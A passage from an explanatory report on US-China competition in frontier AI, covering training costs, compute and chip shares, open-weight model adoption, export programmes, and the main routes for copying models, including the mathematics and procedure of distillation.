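# Competition between American and Chinese AI development, and the copying of models

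## How frontier models are made, and the argument about two blocs

Most discussion about who will control advanced artificial intelligence centres on the United States and China. American companies build the most capable general-purpose models. Chinese companies follow some months behind, and many of them publish their models for anyone to download. Several American companies accuse Chinese ones of training on the outputs of American systems. Many people conclude from this that the world will divide into an American and a Chinese bloc, each a group of countries and companies that depend on one country's chips, models and rules. They also expect that neither side will stay ahead for long, and that the closeness of the contest will determine how fast both sides go and how much care they can take. To judge these predictions, a reader needs to know roughly how a frontier model (one of the most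 capable general-purpose models at a given time) is made, and what exactly a competitor could copy.

### Training

A language model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Training adjusts these weights. Anyone who has the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

Pre-training comes first and uses text on the scale of the internet. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the stage takes weeks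 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

Developers then train the base model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as a question with a good answer or a programming task with working code. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, needs far less data and computing power than pre-training. Much of the expense is paying people to write or check the examples, though developers increasingly use other models to generate them. Training on examples from a stronger model is called distillation, and it is the kind of copying that American companies complain about.

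In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a computer can score the attempts by checking the answer or running the program. Since 2024, developers have used this method to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

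Reinforcement learning was cheap at first. According to *How well does RL scale*, it added about 1 per cent to the cost of the base model in the first reasoning models. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that spending $1 million on this stage instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to raise the sum to hundreds of millions and billions. A year later Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL environments and RL for science*, attributed the major recent gains in capability to this increase in spending.

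Reinforcement learning needs a lot of compute because each attempt teaches the model so little. In pre-training, the model is corrected on every token. On a long task judged only as a success or failure, it may have to write a million tokens to get at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* therefore estimates that such training yields about a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. However, data on how reinforcement learning scales are thin, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out, and developers have probably made it much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

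The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Models improve fairly steadily as spending rises. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. The cost of reaching any given level of ability also falls as the field finds better methods, by Amodei's guess about fourfold a year. A developer that reaches the same level a year later might therefore pay a quarter of the original cost without copying anyone's model.

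The follower may save on research too. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research computing with their spending on the training runs that produced released models. For OpenAI, the final runs took 9.6 per cent of about $5 billion in 2024. For two Chinese developers, over slightly later periods, they took 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. A competitor that already knows which ideas worked could skip much of this, so final runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and with only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu leave the question open.

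### Access and weights

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights private and sell access. Customers type into an application such as ChatGPT, or send requests from a program through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on the provider's servers, so customers never get a copy of it. The provider charges for each use, can monitor and filter requests and answers, and can close an account.

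A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own machines, subject at most to a licence. These models are often loosely called "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and code. Running one can require a lot of memory. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has about three trillion weights, which would take up about 1.5 terabytes even at four bits each.

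Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can trivially switch off safeguards that sit outside the model, such as content filters, and can tamper with the model itself. It also says that open weights spread power more widely and make safety research easier.

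The two strategies differ in their commercial results as well as their risks. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that paid access has brought American companies far more direct revenue, while free weights have made Chinese models popular with developers who watch their costs, including some in Silicon Valley. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

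### Who builds the models

In December 2026 the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as companies with serious models of their own. The Chinese field is far more scattered, with dozens of companies turning out competitive models. These are the ones that matter most for what follows:

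| Chinese developer | Models | Background |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V4 | Began as a side project at a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Start-up in Beijing |
| Z.ai (also Zhipu, or Knowledge Atlas) | GLM | Spun out of Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | M2; H3 for video | Start-up, on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Doubao; Seedance for video | Known abroad for TikTok |
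| Tencent | Hunyuan | Games and messaging |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Phones and household devices |
| Meituan | LongCat | Food delivery |

Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan also maintain model families. Companies from other industries keep entering the field. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the latest entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all starting language models from scratch. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and trained it entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul.

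The start-ups among them earn far less than their American rivals. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

### The argument in five premises

People who reason from two blocs to a conclusion about safety seldom set out every step. Written out, the steps are these:

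1. Only the United States and China will have developers able to build the strongest systems, and everyone else will depend on one of the two.
2. Chinese developers can reproduce a new American capability within months.
3. An American lead is therefore short, whatever America spends.
4. A short lead makes both sides faster and less careful.
5. Safety work therefore loses out to capability work. On a rival reading it becomes the better investment, because money spent on capability ends up helping the rival too.

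The first three premises are empirical. Premise 1 is a forecast about developers and dependence, and evidence on chips, money and customers is relevant to it. Premise 2 can be tested by measurement. Premise 3 follows from Premise 2 only if extra spending does not lengthen the time a copy takes. If a copy always takes six months and American developers double their pace, their lead is still six months, although they now make twice as much progress in that time.

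Premises 4 and 5 concern the incentives that shape what companies and governments will choose to do when a rival is close. Evidence about past behaviour helps in assessing them, but much depends on what each side believes about the other. The competing reading of premise 5 also depends partly on an empirical question, whether safety methods spread as easily as abilities do.

### Where the argument comes from

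An older argument for racing holds nearly the opposite, that whoever wins will stay ahead. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared for Chinese competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the alarm to a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, would dominate irreversibly. After thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause, ChinaTalk's *AI Race* objected that even a very brief gap in capability could do lasting damage to the side behind. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* states the idea more precisely as the "race thesis", which holds that America's best bet is to build AI that confers a decisive strategic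 advantage, even if the attempt provokes its rivals.

Premise 3 contradicts that. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern was perhaps the first to state premises 2 and 3 together clearly, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*. Gwern grants that America might reach AGI a year or two before China, and asks what it would then do. Other countries would now know that AGI was possible and, increasingly, how to build it, and they could "borrow/steal/imitate" the first system. Larks (2024) brought the related thread to a wider audience that November in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes "fast follow" as a deliberate Chinese plan to keep the gap to one or two years with smuggled chips and stolen advances.

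Gwern and Astral Codex Ten thought of the American lead in years. The argument that it was only months grew stronger when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, the previous September, and Amodei judged that R1 "essentially replicates" o1. By July 2026 Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported a perceived lead of weeks. Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, whose new model the article discussed.

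Amodei's essay on R1 is also an early source for premise 1, though a conditional one. He argued that the world of 2026–27 would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides, if China could obtain millions of chips, and "unipolar", at least for a time, if it could not. A few months later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described two systems already taking shape, one around Nvidia's chips and Western data norms, the other around Huawei's Ascend chips. JPMorganChase has since called AI "fundamentally a two-country race". Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI.

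Neither Amodei nor Anthropic accepts premise 3 as it stands. They hold that the lead is short because the United States allows it to be. Anthropic argues that tighter export controls on chips and action against distillation may make it possible to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and accuses them of copying its models, so it stands to gain from the measures it recommends.

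The clearest early statement of premise 4 comes from Amodei's early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Amodei said that if the two countries were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing because the economic and military value was so great, and almost nothing would hold either back. Anthropic later argued that such a close race would also pressure companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments hesitate to regulate.

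The first reading of premise 5 appears in the same ChinaTalk interview, where Amodei suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe, whereas a country with no lead would have no good options. He also endorsed a standard objection to American safety laws, that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

The rival reading is harder to trace to one author, but its parts are easy to find. Gwern asks what winning is worth, which casts doubt on capability spending. Amodei said in the interview that he hoped DeepSeek would copy Anthropic's safety methods. If such methods spread, money spent on them makes both sides' systems safer. Finally, Astral Codex Ten estimates that a large developer could run the kind of safety tests now done by two specialist non-profits for about $25 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the likely $25 billion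 to $75 billion cost of training a model such as GPT-6.

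## Are there two AI blocs?

A country can depend on others for AI in several ways at once. A Korean bank could run a Chinese model on American-designed chips made in Taiwan, under Korean law. The argument's first premise is that only American and Chinese developers will be able to build the strongest systems, and that everyone else will depend on one country or the other. This premise is easier to assess as four separate questions: who can train a frontier model, whose chips the models run on, whose models people in other countries use, and whose rules they follow.

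### Who can train a frontier model

Frontier models take so much compute to train that compute is a fair guide to who is in contention. The writer Dror Poleg sorts the research group Epoch AI's database of notable models by country. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in it.

The United States has far more AI compute and private investment than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18 per cent in all other countries. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in private investment is wider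 than the gap in compute. According to Stanford figures reproduced on the website *US vs China*, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to one. These totals exclude state funding.

Smuggling makes the Chinese share harder to estimate. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated processing power. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all compute in China, which implies a national total of about two million H100-equivalents.

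The United States and China both pass this test, although the United States has about seven times as much compute. A tenth of the world's supply has been enough to keep Chinese developers within months of the American frontier. No developers elsewhere are that close, perhaps because the remaining 18 per cent is spread over so many countries.

### Whose chips

Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Huawei's share is small but growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, each rated about seven times as powerful. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. Huawei's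 best current chip has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100. Huawei compensates by wiring more chips together. One of its systems has 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

Even these chips are only partly Chinese. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. AI chips need fast, stacked memory. Epoch AI estimates that 430,000 of the Ascends made in 2026 use leftover or smuggled foreign supplies of it, and another 80,000 use newly smuggled supplies. That is about a third of the year's output. If Huawei had only Chinese-made fast memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

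China's AI chip market is splitting off from Western suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent that would lift Huawei's AI chip revenue from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. This is due more to American and Chinese restrictions than to buyers' preferences. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese hardware, which shows that developers can do without Western chips, though with drawbacks.

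To the extent that a Chinese chip bloc exists, it is limited to China. The UTS account describes two systems, one around Nvidia and the other around Huawei. Huawei would have to equip other countries too for that account to hold, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with orders at home.

The American side is not purely American either. Its supply chain is an alliance centred on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designs it. A war or blockade around Taiwan would hurt both powers, but China would suffer more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

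### Whose models other countries use

Chinese developers lead by a wide margin in open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. American models had more cumulative downloads than Chinese ones until late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. People also make new models by training existing ones further, and the share of these built on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026.

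Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of this. In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported this as a six-month total, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives it as the cumulative total across all platforms. Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million are better compared with Qwen's 2.045 billion downloads from Hugging Face in 2026, which is still nearly five times Google's figure.

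However, downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model file, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of total downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models were downloaded as often as all models from six rival organisations combined. When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of similar size, two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their class. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had far fewer downloads than expected for theirs.

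Better evidence comes from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to the models they choose and counts the tokens. Among the ten most-used open models there each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to more than 70 per cent in 14 months. Lambert and Brand conclude that the measures show the same trend, and the OpenRouter figures are hard to attribute to automated downloads.

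These numbers leave out closed models, where most of the money goes. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Models with free weights still cost money to run. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, notes that Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and OpenAI charges $30 for its Sol model, but that Kimi reportedly needs far more tokens to reach an answer, which may cancel the saving. A typical foreign company might well use an American model for its hardest work and a small Chinese one for sorting documents, and so appear in both countries' statistics.

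### Whose rules

American rules reach other countries mainly through chips and access to closed models, both of which American companies control. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted about three weeks and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

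The restrictions also affected America's allies. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*, governments and companies reportedly lost access overnight, including Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the episode a wake-up call and described access to frontier models as "critical infrastructure".

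Beijing could not do the same to foreign users of Qwen who run their own copies. As Hugging Face (2026) points out, a government can train an open-weight model further on local data, under its own law and on its own hardware. China could stop its companies from publishing new models, but this would hurt users gradually, as their copies went out of date. The openness that helps Chinese models spread therefore gives China less control over the countries that rely on them than the United States has over countries that rely on American APIs.

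### Selling the whole stack, or giving away one layer

Both countries are trying to get the rest of the world to build on their technology. The American effort is a formal government programme. On 1 April 2026 the Commerce Department invited companies to form consortia offering "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) notes that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies. Approved consortia can get faster export licences. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge, told the International Trade Administration that the aim was a global AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values".

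Companies submitted 78 applications (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the department picked 33 consortia, led by 19 companies (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, 2026). By then the programme had been renamed American SI Exports, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

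It is not clear how much the programme adds, since Microsoft and IBM had little need for a government label to find customers abroad. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued in June that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, and not merely approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

Two further measures are aimed at allies, and the second is the closest thing yet to a bloc with defined members. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that in August the State Department launched a scheme to speed trade in AI-related materials under Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains. In November, nine governments, including the American one, agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times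 report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

China's main AI export is the open-weight model. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a national decision to go "all in" on open source. According to the paper, free weights and low prices attract users, their work improves the models, and the better models attract more users. Alibaba supports the effort commercially by offering Qwen through its cloud service in Southeast Asia and Africa.

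How far Beijing planned this is debatable. Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 but more than 100 models and other releases in 2025, after the worldwide success of DeepSeek's R1. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* describes Moonshot making a similar switch that year. Companies that saw DeepSeek become famous by giving its model away had enough reason to do the same, whatever the government wanted.

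American AI packages and Chinese open models compete less directly than the rhetoric implies. Most open models, including Chinese ones, run best on Nvidia chips, although Chinese developers increasingly add support for Chinese chips. A ministry in Southeast Asia could buy an American package and, unless the contract forbade it, install Qwen, a Chinese model, on the servers.

### One power, two or several

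Amodei thought chips would determine whether the world became bipolar or unipolar. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and he was certain that several American companies would have enough. In a bipolar world, China could pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. In a unipolar one, America and its allies might make their lead last by using their AI to build better AI.

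China's estimated two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 fall between these cases. The national total amounts to "millions of chips", but Amodei expected several American companies to have millions each, and China's stock is divided among dozens of developers and their customers. As a result, China has many capable developers but no data center on the scale of xAI's Colossus 2.

The essay *America First*, written after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, makes a bolder claim, that only one country in the world can produce a frontier model. It argues that if Chinese progress comes largely from training on the outputs of American models, Chinese developers could not overtake American ones that slowed down. The United States could then slow AI progress worldwide by slowing its own companies, without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation without much evidence,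 and that Chinese teams have invented important techniques of their own. Even if Chinese developers could not produce the *next* frontier model alone, they might still produce a strong one, since China would keep its chips, engineers and published methods if American models vanished.

One argument that other powers will matter is their place in the supply chain. Neither superpower can currently do without TSMC, and Huawei's struggles show how important South Korean memory is. Another is that they are building data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 China will hold about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute, Europe about 5 per cent, and all other countries except the United States, including the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea, about 11 per cent. Europe and that last group together would slightly exceed China.

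Several governments are also funding their own models. In 2025 South Korea chose five national champions, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. Switzerland and the European Union fund similar projects. The June cutoff strengthened the case for funding all of these efforts.

The prospects for a third frontier look poor so far. Europe led in open models after ChatGPT appeared, thanks to the French company Mistral, but its share of new derivatives fell from 58 per cent in January 2024 to 4 per cent two years later. Some sovereign projects also rely on American partners, as South Korea does in its data centre agreement with the start-up Reflection AI. Even a data centre in the Gulf may belong to Microsoft, since five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever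 it was located. Third countries do have influence as suppliers, hosts and customers, which lets them bargain with both powers rather than belong to one.

### Products and methods that cross the line

Airbnb's customer service agent is an American product that relies heavily on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb can run its copy wherever it likes, pays Alibaba no usage fees, and could keep the agent running if Alibaba stopped publishing models. It could also switch to another model with some effort. Developers do switch, and Hugging Face finds that engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average. Airbnb's use of Qwen is therefore closer to using a free component than to depending on a supplier.

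Suppose that a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and trains a model there. A count of compute by location would attribute the chips to Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips as Chinese if mainland Chinese customers buy them, so rented chips would appear under their owner, who might be American. Figures for China's share of compute can therefore understate what Chinese developers can use. Every ranking would count the finished model as Chinese. Malaysian law would apply to the data centre and American export rules to the chips, so the company would depend on American permission, but only until training ended.

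Methods cross between the two countries most easily of all. In early 2025 Amodei praised two of DeepSeek's engineering advances. One was better management of the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that saves a model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. The other extended an existing design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token (37 billion of 671 billion in R1). Amodei expected both American and Chinese developers to adopt either advance if they had not already discovered it. By the summer of 2026, according to *America First*, several Chinese techniques had become central to American models, though it names none, and closed developers seldom reveal their designs. Chinese developers do publish many of their methods. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that the most popular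 research papers on its site come largely from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and the Qwen team.

The division into two AI blocs is thus mainly political. Governments are creating it through agreements among allies and export programmes that exclude the other side's technology. China's own chip market is separate, but most of the rest of the world buys from one supply chain that runs through Taiwan. In everyday use there is hardly any division. This could change if Huawei began equipping foreign data centres in large numbers, or if Washington made its customers choose between American chips and Chinese model weights. The rest of the argument does not depend on blocs, because the claims about copying and short leads require only that both countries have developers near the frontier, which they do.

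## Ways to copy a model

The claim that Chinese developers can reproduce an American capability within months can refer to very different acts, from reading a published paper to stealing a file from a data centre. Each gives the copier something different, and much of this copying is legal. There are six main routes, and developers often combine them.

| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier still lacks | Lawful? |
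|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvention after learning that something is possible | Confidence that the goal is reachable, and some hints | The method, data, compute and staff | Yes |
| Published research | The method, as far as the authors describe it | Unpublished details, data, compute | Yes, patents aside |
| Open weights | A complete working model | Usually the training data and code | Yes, within the licence |
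| Distillation | Examples of how the model behaves | The weights, and abilities that the examples do not cover | Generally, but it can breach the provider's terms |
| Theft of weights | A complete working model | The means to build the next one | No |
| Secrets lost through staff or espionage | Methods, designs or code | Compute, data and people able to use them | No, if they are trade secrets |

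The table omits smuggled chips because they are an input to training, not a copy of a model. Smuggling an Nvidia chip into China breaks American export controls, but the chip contains nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI learned by building their models. Its owner can use it to train a model from scratch, run a downloaded one, or train on a rival's outputs.

### Reinvention and published research

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 without revealing how it had trained the model. The announcement showed competitors that long chains of reasoning greatly improved a model's results, so they had reason to look for a method. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, describes several early attempts. One project, Open-o1, fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on long worked solutions and improved their reasoning scores. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University began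 with tree search, in which a program explores many ways through a problem, and turned the results into training examples that included wrong turns and their corrections. DeepSeek found a simpler way. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without worked examples.

Some ideas cannot be kept secret once a product that uses them is on sale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives reasoning models as an example of something outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible trace in the product.

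A published paper also reveals the method. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, appeared in an open paper in 2017, and so did the technique of training a model on human preferences, which later made chatbots usable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider what would have happened if a rival had obtained the preference technique before publication. The rival would have had no new model to run, but it could have improved every model it trained from then on. Publication gave everyone that advantage. They also cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Anyone who reads the papers can use the published part of that improvement, but still has to work out the details the papers omit, such as how the researchers chose their data and which experiments failed.

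### Reuse of open weights

Downloading an open-weight model is the only legal way to get a complete working model without training it. DeepSeek did this to make the smaller reasoning models it released with R1 in January 2025. It built them by fine-tuning Llama models from the American company Meta and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Meta publishes Llama under a licence that lets others build on it.

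Anyone who downloads a model's published weights gets all of its abilities at once, but the weights show only part of how the developer made it. The strongest American models are closed, so a Chinese company cannot reach the American frontier by downloading weights. Developers outside China now build on Chinese weights more often than Chinese developers build on American ones.

### Distillation on probabilities

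Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small one that needed less compute to run. They noticed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers contain information. Given a photo of a BMW, an image classifier may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Ordinary training labels leave out this information because they name only the right answer.

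The network first computes a score *z* for each possible answer. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*T* is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 99.3 per cent, 0.67 per cent and 0.0045 per cent, and the difference between truck and carrot is too small to affect a student's training much. At a temperature of 5 they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent, and the student can learn from all three.

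During training, the student computes its own probabilities at the same raised temperature, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to bring them closer to the teacher's. The quantity to minimise, known as the loss, is

L = −T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ · log q*

Here *pᵢ* is the teacher's softened probability for answer *i*, and *qᵢ* is the student's. The optional second term rewards the student for giving a high probability to the correct answer. This probability, *q\**, is computed at the normal temperature. Hinton and colleagues got the best results when the second term's weight, λ, was small. The factor T² compensates for the softened term's weaker effect on training at higher temperatures.

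"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on handwritten digits. A small network, the student, made 146 errors when trained in the usual way. When it also learned to match the softened probabilities of a large network, the teacher, it made 74, close to the teacher's 67. In another test, the student's training examples contained no 3s. With a single setting corrected, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for the other digits contained information about which of their features resembled a 3.

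### Distillation on written answers

A competitor with paid access to a closed model can rarely train its own model to match the closed model's token probabilities. It would need the probability of every possible token at every step, but providers normally return the finished text and, at most, the probabilities of a few tokens. The two models would also have to split text into tokens in the same way.

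The form that works through an API comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, started from the ideal, a student that matches the teacher's probabilities over all complete translations *y* of a sentence *x*:

L = −Σ_y q(y | x) · log p(y | x)

In this formula *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* the student's. Nobody can compute the sum, because the number of possible translations is astronomical. Kim and Rush therefore kept only one, the best translation ŷ that a search through the teacher's outputs could find:

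L ≈ −log p(ŷ | x) = −Σₖ log p(ŷₖ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ₋₁)

Minimising this is the same as maximising the log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's written answer, token by token. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of text from the internet. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, classes the method as a kind of data augmentation because the teacher only writes more training data.

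With a modern language model the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer collects prompts that call on the abilities it wants, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance solutions with the wrong final result.
4. It fine-tunes the student on the rest.

DeepSeek made its smaller reasoning models by distillation, with R1 as the teacher and about 800,000 examples for the Qwen students. It also trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives average scores of 71.55 for the distilled model and 58.45 for the one trained by reinforcement learning. The French company Mistral made the same comparison with a model of 24 billion weights and found a far smaller advantage for distillation, 60.71 against 58.91.

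*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the advantage of distillation to small models' ability to imitate good reasoning strategies that they seldom discover through trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the main weakness is that a model learns little from each long attempt, whereas in distillation a teacher's solution corrects the student at every token. The student's developer also pays only for the teacher's solution, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the search that found it.

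### Reasoning, grades and transcripts

A student model usually learns more from a teacher model's reasoning than from its final answers alone. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares small student models trained on a teacher's full solutions with ones trained only on its final answers. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights solved 74.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems after training on full solutions, and 6.1 per cent after training on answers alone. On a harder set, it solved 44.2 and 10.4 per cent respectively.

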